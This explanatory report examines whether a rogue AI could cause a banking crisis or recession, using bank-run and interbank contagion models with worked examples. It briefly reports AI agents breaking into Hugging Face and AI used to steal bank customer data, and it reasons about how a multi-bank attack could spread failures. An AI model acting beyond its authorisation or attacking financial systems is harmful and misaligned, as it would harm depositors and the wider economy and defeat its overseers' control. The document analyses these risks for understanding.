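# Could a rogue AI crash the economy through the financial system? Sudden failure and gradual disruption compared

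## What the question asks, and how banks and payments work

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues actions its developer and user did not authorise and would not approve. In finance, the worry is mostly about AI agents, which can run software or move money as well as answer questions. In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, a rival AI company, then warned that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet. His warning, as quoted in NDTV's *AI Swarm Could Take Over Internet In 6 To 12 Months*, was not about banks. In November, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, spoke of rogue agents that might exploit weaknesses in the financial system, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

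This report asks whether a rogue AI could cause a banking crisis or a recession by attacking or destabilising financial institutions. The answer depends partly on speed. A sudden failure is a loss or stoppage that happens within minutes to days, faster than banks, creditors and authorities can adjust. Gradual disruption causes losses or changes in business over months or years, and may do a different kind of harm even if the total loss is the same.

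### Four outcomes

People who talk about AI "crashing the economy" may mean any of four events, and someone could expect one without expecting the others.

A market fall is a drop in the prices of shares, bonds or other assets. It makes their owners poorer, and those who bought with borrowed money may have to sell to repay it. This can lead to a fire sale, in which forced selling lowers prices and causes losses for others who hold the same assets. But a pension fund whose shares lose a tenth of their value can still pay this month's pensions, and people still receive their wages.

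A bank's failure hurts its owners, some of its lenders and the borrowers who have to find credit elsewhere, though the harm doesn't have to spread further. In December 1930, during a wave of American bank failures, New York depositors rushed to withdraw their money, but only from the branches of a single bank.

A banking crisis happens when distress at many banks at once cuts lending and payments across the economy. In the large banking crises between 1970 and 2007, lost output averaged about 20% of GDP over the first four years.

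A recession is a broad fall in output and employment that lasts for months or longer. A banking crisis can cause one, because firms that cannot borrow cut investment and staff, but so can many other things. Canada, for example, went through the depression of the 1930s without any bank runs.

Part of the confusion arises because "AI risk" in finance can also mean that investors may have paid too much for AI companies. The Financial Stability Board monitors the financial system on behalf of the G20 countries. In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, its chair, Andrew Bailey (2026), warned that markets remained vulnerable to a disorderly correction and also cautioned about frontier AI, the most capable systems. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) presented the caution about AI as a warning about cyber risk.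 CNA reported that the contacts the Federal Reserve surveyed for its own stability report that November also named cyberattacks, complicated AI financing and a possible fall in share prices together.

The journalist Gillian Tett, in *How can we tackle AI's financial risks?*, separates two worries about AI and finance. Some investors fear that the AI share bubble will burst or that data-centre debt will default, while many of those attending the UN General Assembly were asking whether malevolent people would use AI to attack infrastructure such as financial markets. The bubble could burst without any AI system doing anything, so it bears on the question of rogue AI only indirectly, for instance if it leaves banks weaker when an attack comes.

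### Four causes

Suppose a large bank stops making payments. An AI agent may have entered the bank's systems against the wishes of everyone who built or ran the agent. A criminal may have told an AI system to do the same thing. A software supplier may have sent a defective AI tool to this bank and thirty others. Or thousands of customers' AI assistants may have moved money out on the same morning, each for a sensible reason and without any malfunction. These cases would look the same to customers, but they call for different evidence and different remedies.

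To establish that a rogue AI was responsible, investigators need the instructions that people gave the system and a record of what it then did. Judging whether a rogue AI could do such a thing in future requires evidence both of how often AI systems act outside their instructions and of whether they can get past a bank's defences. A break-in at a technology company is good evidence of a tendency to act outside instructions, but weaker evidence about banks, because their defences and back-up arrangements may be quite different.

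Misuse is harm done by a person who directs an AI system to do it. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* relays an allegation by the security company CrowdStrike that a hacker used Chinese AI models to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, then used Anthropic's coding agent to look for buyers. Evidence about misuse concerns people's means and motives as much as the AI systems they use. Most thieves want money or something to sell, and a thief who steals by bank transfer needs the payment system to keep working at least until the money arrives. A hostile government might want the payment system to stop working.

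The harm from a faulty tool that many firms use depends on how many banks rely on the same supplier, what the tool does for them, and how long they can manage without it. Because there is no attacker, records of ordinary software failures are more useful here than evidence about the intentions of hackers or the behaviour of rogue agents. A defect in a tool that approves payments could stop business at every bank using it on the same day, while the same defect rate in a tool that drafts marketing letters would be a nuisance however many banks used it.

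Problems caused by many sound tools acting alike are harder to detect, because an inspector who examined each tool would find nothing wrong. In February 2025, Barr said that AI agents told to maximise profit might converge on the same strategies, and that this herding could amplify market swings (Bloomberg Law, *Fed’s Barr Says AI’s Speed Presents Risks at Wide Scale*, 2025). By November 2026 he had added that legitimate agents acting at great speed for ordinary customers could accelerate bank runs. Evidence for these effects has to come from observing many agents at once, in market data, simulations or experiments. Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024) expects current forms of AI to amplify existing threats to financial stability.

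The boundaries can be unclear in practice. Barr also noted that a bank may be unable to confirm whether a customer has authorized an AI agent that tries to act in their account. A thief's agent and the customer's own assistant might both have a valid password.

People can also suspect AI before anyone has traced the fault. In November 2026, disruptions hit Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase. The US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on television that an unnamed technology contact thought superintelligence might be responsible, although Mullin himself was 98% certain that the incidents were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that JPMorgan Chase later blamed a software bug and Microsoft a shortage of network capacity, and that the aviation failure was traced to the installation of a router.

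### Why a sound bank can be unable to pay

Any account of bank failure relies heavily on the concepts of solvency and liquidity. A bank is solvent if its assets are worth more than its debts, and liquid if it can pay what is due now. It can be either one without the other, as the following example shows. The units could be millions or billions of any currency.

| What the bank owns | Amount | Where the money came from | Amount |
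|---|---:|---|---:|
| Cash and reserves (its money at the central bank) | 10 | Deposits | 80 |
| Government bonds | 20 | Other debt | 12 |
| Loans to households and firms | 70 | Equity | 8 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

The bank has assets of 100 and owes 92. The remaining 8 is equity, the owners' stake, which is how much the bank can lose before its debts exceed its assets. The bank is therefore solvent, but it can pay out only 10 immediately. Even if its loans are excellent, a household with a 25-year mortgage does not have to repay it early when the bank is short of cash.

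Suppose depositors now withdraw 40. The bank pays the first 10 from cash and the next 20 by selling its bonds, at full value if the bond market is calm. It has only loans left to sell for the last 10. A buyer who has one afternoon to examine them and knows the bank is desperate may offer half their value. At that price, the bank must sell loans worth 20 to raise 10. It is left with loans of 50 and debts of 52, so it is insolvent by 2, even though all its borrowers were going to repay in full.

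The result depends heavily on the price at which the loans sell. If buyers pay 80% of the loans' value, the bank loses only 2.5 for every 10 it raises, and its equity runs out when withdrawals reach 62. If buyers pay half the loans' value, equity runs out when withdrawals reach 38.

In the opposite case, borrowers default and 9 of the loans become worthless, so assets fall to 91 against debts of 92. The bank is insolvent, but it still has 10 in cash and can keep making payments for some time, as long as depositors leave their money in.

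The table leaves out computer failures. A bank with plenty of cash but a failed payment system also cannot pay, although it has lost no money and remains solvent. A supplier waiting for a transfer goes unpaid, just as if the bank had run out of cash. Damage to the bank's records would be worse, because outsiders, and perhaps the bank's own managers, could no longer tell whether it was solvent.

### Deposits and deposit insurance

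In law and accounting, a deposit is a loan from the customer to the bank, and the customer can usually demand it back at any time. The bank lends most of the money out for years. This normally works because customers need cash at different times and for unrelated reasons, so a modest reserve covers their withdrawals. It stops working in a bank run, when many depositors or lenders withdraw at once, each afraid of being last. A false rumour is enough to start a run. Even depositors who know the rumour is false have reason to withdraw if others are likely to believe it.

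Deposit insurance removes most of the reason to hurry, because a public scheme promises to repay each depositor up to a limit if the bank fails. In Australia the limit is 250,000 Australian dollars, according to iAfrica's *Banks Brace for Wave of AI-Powered Cyberattacks*, so a customer with 400,000 in one bank has 150,000 uninsured. Families rarely exceed the limit, but a company that keeps next month's payroll in its account may have nearly all of its money above it, and a finance director can move that money with one instruction. The 12 of "other debt" in the table, which might be overnight loans from other banks and investment funds, would not be insured either.

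Insurance against a bank's failure is separate from protection against theft. iAfrica adds that an Australian regulator ensures that banks reimburse fraudulent transactions where the customer was not at fault, so the loss from such a theft reduces the bank's equity. Neither protection helps much when a sound bank's systems are down. Even insured depositors may worry about temporarily losing access to their money. Authorities know this, so the American deposit insurer keeps its takeovers of failing banks secret until they happen and reopens the branches under new ownership on the next business day, which requires intact records.

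### Settlement and the central bank

When a tenant who banks with Bank A pays rent of 1,000 to a landlord who banks with Bank B, Bank A lowers the tenant's balance and Bank B raises the landlord's. Bank B now owes its customer 1,000 more, so Bank A must compensate it. Both banks hold reserves in accounts at the central bank, which moves 1,000 from Bank A's account to Bank B's. This transfer is called settlement, and the payment system is the network through which banks settle what they and their customers owe each other.

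Some payment systems settle each large payment separately and at once. Others add up the day's payments and settle only the difference. If bank A's customers sent 60 to bank B and B's customers sent 55 to A, then A pays B 5. Settling the difference takes far less cash, but until settlement the banks are in effect lending to each other. Where banks settle payment by payment, they rely on incoming money to fund what they send out. In both systems, a bank that stops sending payments causes problems for other banks that were counting on the money.

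The central bank creates the reserves that banks use to settle payments. It is also the lender of last resort, which means it lends to banks when nobody else will. In the example above, the bank that was 10 short could have borrowed 10 from the central bank, pledging some of its loans as security. It would then have loans of 70 and debts of 62, so its equity would still be 8, less the interest. In 1873 the English writer Walter Bagehot set out the classic rule that a central bank should lend freely to solvent banks, against good security and at a high rate of interest. If depositors trust the central bank to do this, they may never start the run.

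Central bank lending has limits. A loan does not restore equity that a bank has lost. It is difficult to tell quickly whether a bank is insolvent or only short of cash, and the economist Charles Goodhart has called it a myth that a central bank can do so reliably. A central bank can create only its own currency, which is little use to banks with debts in another currency. Lending also does not repair failed computer systems.

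### The two main views

On one view, a capable enough attack could stop payments at one or more important banks, and depositors and lenders who could not tell which banks were sound would pull their money from many of them. Many insiders at AI companies take at least the first step seriously and expect a major cyberattack that could knock out financial services, according to Axios reporting summarised by Entrepreneur.

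On the other view, AI may well disrupt markets and cause large losses at some banks, but the banks' equity and cash, along with deposit insurance and central bank lending, would prevent a collapse. Other sceptics doubt that the attack itself is plausible. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called Amodei's swarm "far-fetched".

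## Economic theory: how one bank's failure spreads

When a bank fails, it can harm other banks in several ways. Depositors elsewhere may panic and withdraw their money. Banks that lent to the failed bank may not be repaid. A fire sale by the failing bank may reduce the value of what other banks own, and lenders may start to doubt any bank that resembles it. Economists call this spread of distress contagion and have modelled each route.

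Most of the models start from a loss or a scare and calculate which banks fail next. They have nothing to do with AI, but the arithmetic is the same whether the first loss came from bad mortgages, a thief or a rogue AI. The outcome depends heavily on how many banks suffer the first loss, though, and an attack may differ from ordinary bad luck in that respect.

### Bank runs

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) sets out economists' standard account of bank runs. In its model, people deposit money at date 0, and the bank invests it in projects that pay off at date 2. If the bank stops a project at date 1, it recovers only what it put in. At date 1, some depositors discover that they need their money immediately, while the others can wait. Only the depositor knows which group they are in, so nobody can sell ordinary insurance against needing money early.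 A bank can offer something similar by promising anyone who withdraws at date 1 slightly more than they deposited. This leaves less for the depositors who wait, but they still profit from the finished projects.

Suppose a hundred people each deposit 1 in a bank. The bank invests the money in projects that return 1.5 for every 1 invested if they are finished, and it promises 1.1 to anyone who withdraws early. Twenty people need their money early, so the bank stops enough projects to pay them a total of 22. The remaining 78 grows to 117, which gives the eighty patient depositors about 1.46 each. They are right to wait because they would have received only 1.1 by withdrawing early.

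But they are right only if they expect the other patient depositors to wait too. If everybody tries to withdraw at date 1, the bank owes 110 but can raise only 100, even if it stops every project. It pays the first ninety people in the queue and has almost nothing left for the last ten. Anyone who waits until date 2 gets nothing. A depositor who expects a run should therefore join it, even if they know that every project is sound.

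Both outcomes are equilibria, which means that no depositor could do better by acting differently, given what the others do. Someone who waits receives R(1 − rf)/(1 − f), where R is the return on a finished project, r is the promised early payment and f is the fraction of deposits withdrawn early. With the numbers above, waiting pays more than 1.1 if no more than 72 of the hundred withdraw early, but if 73 or more do, it is better to join the run.

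A bank cannot easily remove this weakness. If it promised only 1.0 at date 1, it could always pay everyone and no run would start. But depositors would then do no better than if they owned the projects themselves.

Diamond and Dybvig suggest that almost anything could shift depositors from one equilibrium to the other, provided they all see it. Their examples are a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, a gloomy government forecast and even sunspots. An attacker might therefore cause a run without taking any money, if an outage or forged announcement persuaded enough people that others were about to withdraw. The model gives no reason to think this likely, however, because it does not determine which equilibrium depositors will end up in. For the same reason, it cannot be used to predict whether a day without online banking would start a run.

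Later models deal with this gap. *Financial Contagion through Capital Connections* (Dasgupta, 2000) assumes that depositors have incomplete information, which leaves a single equilibrium with a definite probability of failure. Contagion can still occur in this model because banks hold deposits with one another, so one bank's failure can damage those connected to it.

The bank in Diamond and Dybvig's model represents the whole banking industry, so money withdrawn from it leaves the banking system. In a real run on one bank, most people move their money to another bank. The second bank then has more cash than it needs and could lend the surplus back to the first if it believed the first was sound. This makes a run on one bank easier to contain than a run on all of them.

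One remedy Diamond and Dybvig examined is for the bank to announce that it will stop paying after a certain number of withdrawals. If the bank in the example stops at thirty, it pays out 33, and the remaining seventy depositors share about 100 at date 2, or 1.44 each, so a patient depositor has no reason to run. This works well when the bank knows how many people will need cash, but if forty need it and the bank stops at thirty, ten of them go without.

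Deposit insurance avoids that problem. A government can keep its promise to repay depositors because it can tax, and when the number of people who need cash is predictable, the promise costs nothing because nobody runs. In the model, a lender of last resort can also prevent runs as long as the bank's assets carry no risk. If the assets are risky, the central bank has to decide which banks to rescue, and depositors may run because they doubt it will rescue theirs. Diamond and Dybvig thought this happened in the 1930s, when the Federal Reserve let banks borrow little.

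In Diamond and Dybvig's model, bank runs can directly cause a recession. During a run, a bank calls in loans to raise cash, and the borrowers abandon investments that would have paid off. To support this, Diamond and Dybvig cited Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the Federal Reserve, who had found that bank runs predicted economic distress better than the money supply did.

### Debts between banks

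Banks lend to each other partly to protect themselves against large withdrawals. In *Financial Contagion*, Allen and Gale (2000) model banks in several regions whose customers need cash at different times. Each bank keeps deposits with banks in other regions and draws on them when its own customers withdraw more than usual. If total demand for cash is predictable, this arrangement works as well as any could.

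A system in which banks hold deposits with each other is also fragile. When one region unexpectedly needs more cash and the other regions have none to spare, the bank there withdraws its deposits from banks elsewhere, which then withdraw their own deposits from other banks. These withdrawals add no new cash to the system, so eventually a bank has to sell its long-term assets at a loss. Allen and Gale showed that a small shock in one region could spread this way through the whole economy.

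How far a bank's failure spreads depends on which banks have lent to each other. Allen and Gale compared simple networks of four banks. *Financial Contagion Revisited* (2017) summarises their finding that a complete network, in which every bank is linked to every other, was more robust than an incomplete one. When one bank fails in a complete network, the other three share the loss, whereas if the four are linked in a ring, one neighbour takes all of it.

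To work out which banks fail after a given loss, we also need to know how much each bank pays the others. This is difficult when debts run in a circle, because what A can pay depends on what it receives from C, which depends on what C receives from B, which depends on A. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, solved this problem by having each bank pay the lesser of what it owes and what it has, or min(d, a + r), where d is its debts, a is its assets outside the banking network and r is what the other banks actually pay it. Creditors of equal rank share any shortfall in proportion to their claims.

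Eisenberg and Noe proved that at least one set of payments always satisfies this rule for every bank at once, and that under mild conditions there is only one. To find it, one can assume that every bank pays in full, calculate what each could then afford to pay, and repeat the calculation with those lower figures until the numbers stop changing.

### A ring of three banks

Suppose three identical banks, A, B and C, each have outside assets of 100, such as loans and bonds. Each owes 95 to its depositors, whom it must pay first. A also owes 10 to B, B owes 10 to C, and C owes 10 to A. So each bank has assets of 110, debts of 105 and equity of 5.

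If A loses 8, its outside assets fall to 92. With the 10 from C, it has 102. After paying its depositors 95, it has only 7 left to pay the 10 it owes B, so it defaults, meaning it fails to pay a debt in full. B's equity covers the missing 3, so B still pays C as normal.

If A loses 20, it has only 90, including the money from C. All of this goes to A's depositors, who are still 5 short, and B receives nothing. B pays its own depositors 95 out of its 100 and has 5 left for C, so B defaults too. C now has 105, exactly enough to pay its depositors and A, so it does not default, but its equity is zero. The loss of 20 has used up the equity of all three banks, 15 in total, and A's depositors bear the remaining 5.

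The last column of the table adds a fire sale that lowers the value of everybody's outside assets by 1%.

| | A loses 8 | A loses 20 | A loses 20 and prices fall 1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A's outside assets | 92 | 80 | 79.2 |
| C pays A (of 10) | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| A pays its depositors (of 95) | 95 | 90 | 87.2 |
| A pays B (of 10) | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B's outside assets | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| B pays its depositors (of 95) | 95 | 95 | 95 |
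| B pays C (of 10) | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| B's remaining equity | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C's outside assets | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| C pays its depositors (of 95) | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| C's remaining equity | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Banks in default | A | A and B | A, B and C |

Without the fall in prices, C would survive even if A lost all its outside assets. B can lose at most the 10 that A owes it, and B and C together have enough equity, also 10, to absorb that loss. A 1% fall in prices can cause losses beyond this limit because it affects B and C directly, whatever A owes them.

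### Fire sales and lost confidence

A fall of 1% matters so much because banks have little equity compared with their assets. Each bank in the ring loses 1, a fifth of its equity, and may then have to sell more assets. At the start, each bank's assets are 22 times its equity. After the loss, it has assets of 109 and equity of 4. If a regulator or nervous lenders will not accept a ratio above 22, the bank must cut its assets to 88 by selling 21 and using the proceeds to repay debt. Those sales may lower prices again.

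This also makes smaller losses more dangerous. When A loses only 8, B and C both survive if prices hold. But B defaults if prices fall by a little over 1%, and C defaults as well if they fall by about 2.4%. How far prices fall depends on who is willing to buy. If pension funds with cash to spare think the assets are cheap, the fall may stop quickly.

Doubts about a bank can also cost its lenders money before it misses a payment. If A starts to look weaker, the market value of its debt to B falls, and B must record a loss immediately if it has to value its assets at market prices. B then looks weaker too, and its own lenders may have to write down what it owes them.

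Glasserman and Young (2013), in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, expect such write-downs to matter much more than unpaid debts. They cite an estimate from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, that write-downs caused about two-thirds of the losses banks attributed to their trading partners' credit risk in the 2007–2009 crisis, while actual defaults caused only about one-third. These losses can spread even when lenders don't withdraw their money, as they would in a run.

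A failure can also spread between banks that owe each other nothing. Depositors who see one bank fail may look for others that resemble it, as some did after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. After a cyberattack, they might look for banks that share a software supplier or use a similar AI tool. It might be reasonable to fear for those banks, since the same attack could work again, and a sound bank could struggle to prove quickly that its systems were clean.

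Banks can also fear that other banks will default, much as depositors fear that other depositors will withdraw. Suppose no bank in the ring has lost anything yet, but legal proceedings would tie up a defaulting bank's remaining money for so long that other banks would receive nothing. If each bank pays, they can all pay. But if each bank receives nothing, it has only 100, of which its depositors take 95. It cannot pay the 10 it owes, so it defaults, and the next bank receives nothing either. Three healthy banks could all fail this way. They could avoid it by cancelling the debts, since each bank owes as much as it is owed, but that is harder when hundreds of banks have debts of different sizes and dates.

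Eisenberg and Noe's original rule leaves out such costs of default. When these costs are included, the same losses may allow more than one set of payments, so a supervisor who calculates only the best outcome could miss a much worse one. *Computing Tarski Fixed Points in Financial Networks* (2026) gives an efficient way to calculate the lowest set of payments.

### Whether more links help

Allen and Gale's result suggests that banks are safer when each spreads its lending over many others. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) found that this depends on the size of the loss. Dense links make the system more stable when losses are small enough, but when losses exceed a certain size, the same links spread them and make the system more fragile.

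An example with four banks shows the change. Each bank again has outside assets of 100, deposits of 95 and equity of 5, but now owes other banks 18 in total and has lent them 18. In the sparse version, A and B lend only to each other, as do C and D. In the dense version, each bank owes 6 to each of the other three.

| Loss at A | Defaults in the sparse network | Defaults in the dense network |
|---:|---|---|
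| 15 | A and B | A |
| 30 | A and B | A, B, C and D |

If A loses 15, B cannot absorb the shortfall alone in the sparse network, but B, C and D can absorb it together in the dense one. If A loses 30, it pays the other banks nothing. In the sparse network, C and D are unaffected because they have no dealings with A or B. In the dense network, B, C and D each lose 6, which is more than their equity, so they all default. The dense network becomes the more fragile one once A's loss exceeds 20, the four banks' combined equity.

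Other models rank the networks differently. *Liquidity Flows in Interbank Networks* (2013) found that a star, in which the other banks all deal through one hub, was safer than a complete network. The hub passes cash from banks that have too much to banks that have too little, without large debts between them. The comparison was about defaults and did not consider an attacker choosing a target. An attacker who stopped the hub would cut every other bank off from the rest.

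In *Contagion in Financial Networks*, Gai and Kapadia (2008) noted that it was debatable how far results from a few banks in a fixed pattern apply to real banking systems, so they studied networks of arbitrary shape. They found that contagion could be very unlikely but extremely widespread when it happened. In their view, a system's survival of large shocks in the past is not a reliable guide to the future. The same caution would apply to banks' survival of a great many cyberattacks so far.

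### How much damage unpaid debts do

Glasserman and Young asked how much worse links between banks make losses. They compared a banking network with an imaginary one, made up of the same banks without debts to each other, and applied random losses to both. They needed to know each bank's size, its equity and the share of its debts owed to other banks, but very little about who had lent to whom.

Researchers have found that unpaid debts alone seldom bring down many banks. In a wide range of cases, a group of banks is more likely to fail because each suffers its own loss than because one bank's failure causes the others to fail. The exceptions are mainly cases where the first bank to fail is much larger than the others, has little equity for its size and owes a large share of its debts to other banks.

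They then looked at the 50 largest banks in a 2011 European stress test, in which supervisors checked how banks would fare in a bad year. Through unpaid debts alone, a typical bank in this group could not topple a set of other banks whose combined equity was more than 3.2 times its own. Glasserman and Young also calculated that if no bank had more than a 1% chance of failing from its own losses, the links between banks would add at most 1.75% to expected losses. Even if each default destroyed a further 50 cents for every euro the bank could not pay, the links would add at most 4.2%.

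These figures use balance sheets from the end of 2010, and Glasserman and Young had to estimate how much each bank owed to others. But their general finding agrees with several earlier simulations, in which unpaid debts alone also rarely caused contagion. Glasserman and Young thought contagion could still cause large losses, but only when combined with something else, such as fire sales, a shortage of cash or lost confidence.

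Part of the disagreement with Acemoglu and his colleagues is about who gets paid first. Glasserman and Young point out that Acemoglu and his colleagues rank debts to other banks below debts to outsiders, which keeps more of each loss within the banking network. The three-bank ring uses the same ranking. If A's depositors and B ranked equally, a loss of 20 would leave A with 90 to pay debts of 105, or about 86 cents for each dollar. B would get 8.6 of the 10 it is owed and survive. B would default only if A lost more than 57.5, and a 1% fall in prices after the loss of 20 would not cause any other bank to fail.

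More of the loss would fall on A's depositors, who would be 13.6 short instead of 5. If they had insurance, the insurer would pay most of it. Glasserman and Young doubt that a model can rank creditors by type, because banks and ordinary firms hold the same kinds of bank debt. The real order of payment depends on each country's insolvency law, so it is unwise to draw strong conclusions from a cascade that appears under only one of the two rankings.

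### An attacker who hits several banks at once

The calculations so far mostly begin with a loss at one bank. Suppose instead that an attacker takes 8 from A and 8 from B in the three-bank ring. Either loss alone would cause only one default, but together they cause all three banks to default, including C, which was not attacked. A cannot pay B in full, and B, after its own loss, can pay C nothing. C has only 5 left after paying its depositors, so it cannot pay all of the 10 it owes A. The two losses total 16, which is less than the 20 that A lost in the earlier example, where C survived.

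With equal ranking, only A and B would default, and C would keep most of its equity. But an attacker who could reach all three banks would not need contagion, because a loss of 6 at each, 18 in total, would make every bank default under either ranking.

Glasserman and Young's example has the same feature. A large bank with equity of 10 owes money to four small banks with equity of 5 each. A loss at the large bank has to exceed 80 to bring down all five, but if each bank suffers its own loss, a total of just over 30 is enough. Their point was that one enormous loss may be less likely than several modest ones. For an attacker, what matters is the effort each approach takes, which depends on whether breaking into five banks is five times as hard as breaking into one. It may be only slightly harder if the banks rely on the same supplier or the same AI model.

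An attack on several banks also undermines the 1.75% ceiling, which assumes that each bank has at most a 1% chance of failing from its own losses. If an attack raised that chance to 20% at every bank, the same formula would give a ceiling of about 35%, on top of much larger direct losses. An attacker who selected particular banks would also break the assumption that losses, relative to bank size, follow the same pattern at every bank.

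Acemoglu and colleagues' result applies to the same case, because several simultaneous losses can push a densely linked system past the point where it can absorb them. In the dense network of four banks, the others can jointly absorb a loss of 15 at A, but not if B and C have already lost most of their equity in the same attack. The two papers' conclusions therefore differ less for an attack on many banks than for the failure of one. Under either account, a system's ability to survive one bank's failure does not show that it could survive several at once.

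An attacker would still have to cause very large losses. In the ring, A defaults only after losing more than 5% of its outside assets, and few thefts come close to that share of a large bank's assets. Destroying or altering the bank's records might cause losses that large if nobody could restore them. Otherwise the attack would have to work indirectly, by frightening depositors and lenders or by forcing banks to sell assets. Deposit insurance and central bank lending could then limit the damage.

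These calculations start with a loss of assets, so they do not fit well when a bank only stops making payments. If A's computers fail, B's equity is unchanged because A still owes it the 10, but B may have to borrow cash to pay C.

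## Economic theory: why a sudden loss differs from a gradual one

Most models of contagion produce the same result whether the first loss took an afternoon or ten years. But a real bank can survive a gradual loss that would have ruined it if sudden, because it has time to earn money, charge more for its loans and find new investors, and the authorities have time to step in.

### Two ways to lose 10

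The bank in the earlier example has assets of 100, debts of 92 and equity of 8. Suppose it earns 1.5 a year before any unusual losses and pays no dividends, so all its earnings add to its equity. If it loses 10 in a single day, its equity falls to minus 2. If it loses 2 a year for five years, it loses the same 10 but earns 7.5 over that time and ends with equity of 5.5.

| Equity | Loses 10 on the first day, but stays open | Loses 2 a year | Loses 3.5 a year |
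|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At the start | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| After the first day | −2 | 8 | 8 |
| After 1 year | −0.5 | 7.5 | 6 |
| After 2 years | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| After 3 years | 2.5 | 6.5 | 2 |
| After 4 years | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| After 5 years | 5.5 | 5.5 | −2 |

If the bank could stay open after the sudden loss, it would also end with 5.5, and it would need only sixteen months of earnings to get back above zero. It probably won't stay open that long, because uninsured depositors have a strong reason to withdraw their money from a bank whose debts exceed its assets, and a supervisor has grounds to close it. So the extra harm from a sudden loss depends on what creditors and supervisors do during those sixteen months.

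Earnings offset losses only slowly. At 1.5 a year, the bank earns about 0.004 a day, which is too little to help with a loss that happens in one afternoon.

Charging more for loans takes time too, because a bank usually can't raise the rate on a fixed-rate loan until the borrower renews it. Suppose a fifth of the bank's 70 in loans comes up for renewal at the start of each year, and the bank charges one percentage point more on those. Its extra income rises from 0.14 in the first year to 0.7 in the fifth and totals 2.1 over the five years, which would lift the final equity on the gradual path from 5.5 to 7.6. Some borrowers may go to cheaper banks, so raising rates works best when competitors have suffered similar losses.

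Investors can provide new capital within weeks if they believe they know how big the loss is. Someone who puts 5 into the bank when its equity is minus 2 gets a bank with equity of 3, because the first 2 only covers the creditors' losses. Later profits may justify that, but few investors would agree to it on the day of an attack, when nobody knows whether the bank has lost 10 or 20.

The authorities can stop a weakening bank from paying dividends, press it to raise capital or find a stronger bank to take it over, as long as they notice the problem early enough. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026), which covers most American commercial banks from 1863 to 2024, found that failures were highly predictable from simple figures in published accounts, so US authorities could usually have noticed in time. The Richmond Fed notes in its summary of the research that bad loans rise in the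 years before a failure. But time also lets authorities put off an unpopular decision, and many have done so.

All this assumes that the bank's earnings hold up, but they may not if AI is slowly taking away its business or its borrowers' incomes. If earnings start at 1.5 and fall by 0.3 each year, losses of 2 a year leave the bank with 2.5 after five years instead of 5.5. By then it earns almost nothing, and it becomes insolvent two years later.

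### When a slow loss ends in a run

With losses of 3.5 a year, the bank's equity reaches minus 2 only at the end of the fifth year. But uninsured depositors who foresee this have no reason to stay that long, so they could run as soon as the forecast becomes widely known, and the gradual loss would then end in a sudden failure.

How early such a run could succeed depends on how much value a forced closure would destroy. In the simple model in *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026), the authorities close a bank that runs out of cash, and its loans are then worth less to anyone else than they were to the bank. Depositors who stay can still expect full repayment if the bank's equity is large enough to cover this loss. If equity is smaller than the loss, a run can bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived.

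In the example, suppose that closure would destroy a tenth of the loans' value, or 7, and that the bank replaces its bad loans so that the total stays at 70. With equity of 8, the bank is safe from this kind of run. If it loses 3.5 a year, it becomes exposed by the end of the first year, when its equity is 6. Even if it loses only 2 a year, it becomes exposed by the end of the third year, although it would never become insolvent if everyone stayed.

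The run also has to be large enough. The bank has 30 in cash and government bonds, so if the bond market is calm it can pay out 30 without selling any loans. Uninsured depositors and other lenders can force it to close if they hold 40 between them, but not if they hold only 25.

Real depositors have been much slower to react than the ones in this argument. If most of them had looked five years ahead and left at once, banks would have failed long before their financial statements looked bad. Because bank failures were predictable, Correia and colleagues conclude that depositors are often "sleepy", even without deposit insurance. Runs were common before insurance existed, but they mostly brought down banks that were already insolvent.

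Their evidence for this includes how little creditors recovered from failed banks. In the historical American system, failed banks repaid 75% of outstanding claims on average, and the figure was also low for those that had suffered a run. In their model, a solvent bank could repay so little only if closure destroyed at least a quarter of the value of its remaining loans, which is possible but would be a large loss. Runs on stronger banks usually ended without failure, for example because other banks lent to them, investors put in new equity, or the banks temporarily suspended withdrawals.

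This makes it less likely that an attacker could destroy a strong bank just by frightening its depositors. It is weaker evidence about a bank whose computers have also failed, because other banks will hesitate to lend to a bank that can't show them its accounts.

### Hidden losses and borrowed money

A gradual loss can also look sudden to depositors if nobody outside the bank knew about it. Suppose the bank losing 3.5 a year conceals its losses for three years. Its accounts include its earnings but not the losses, so they show equity of 12.5 when the true figure is 2. On the day the truth comes out, its reported equity falls by 10.5. Depositors may well ask whether the remaining 2 is real and whether other banks have been hiding something too.

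Losses can be hidden without fraud. American interest rates rose from almost zero to about 4.6% in the year to March 2023, which lowered the market value of loans and bonds that paid the old, lower rates. Banks don't have to show this loss in their accounts if they plan to hold the assets to maturity. *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the assets of American banks had lost 10% of their value on average. The total loss, about $2 trillion, roughly equaled the banks' combined capital.

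About 500 banks had larger hidden losses than Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed within two days in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank stood out because uninsured deposits funded 78% of its assets, and only 1% of banks relied more heavily on uninsured money.

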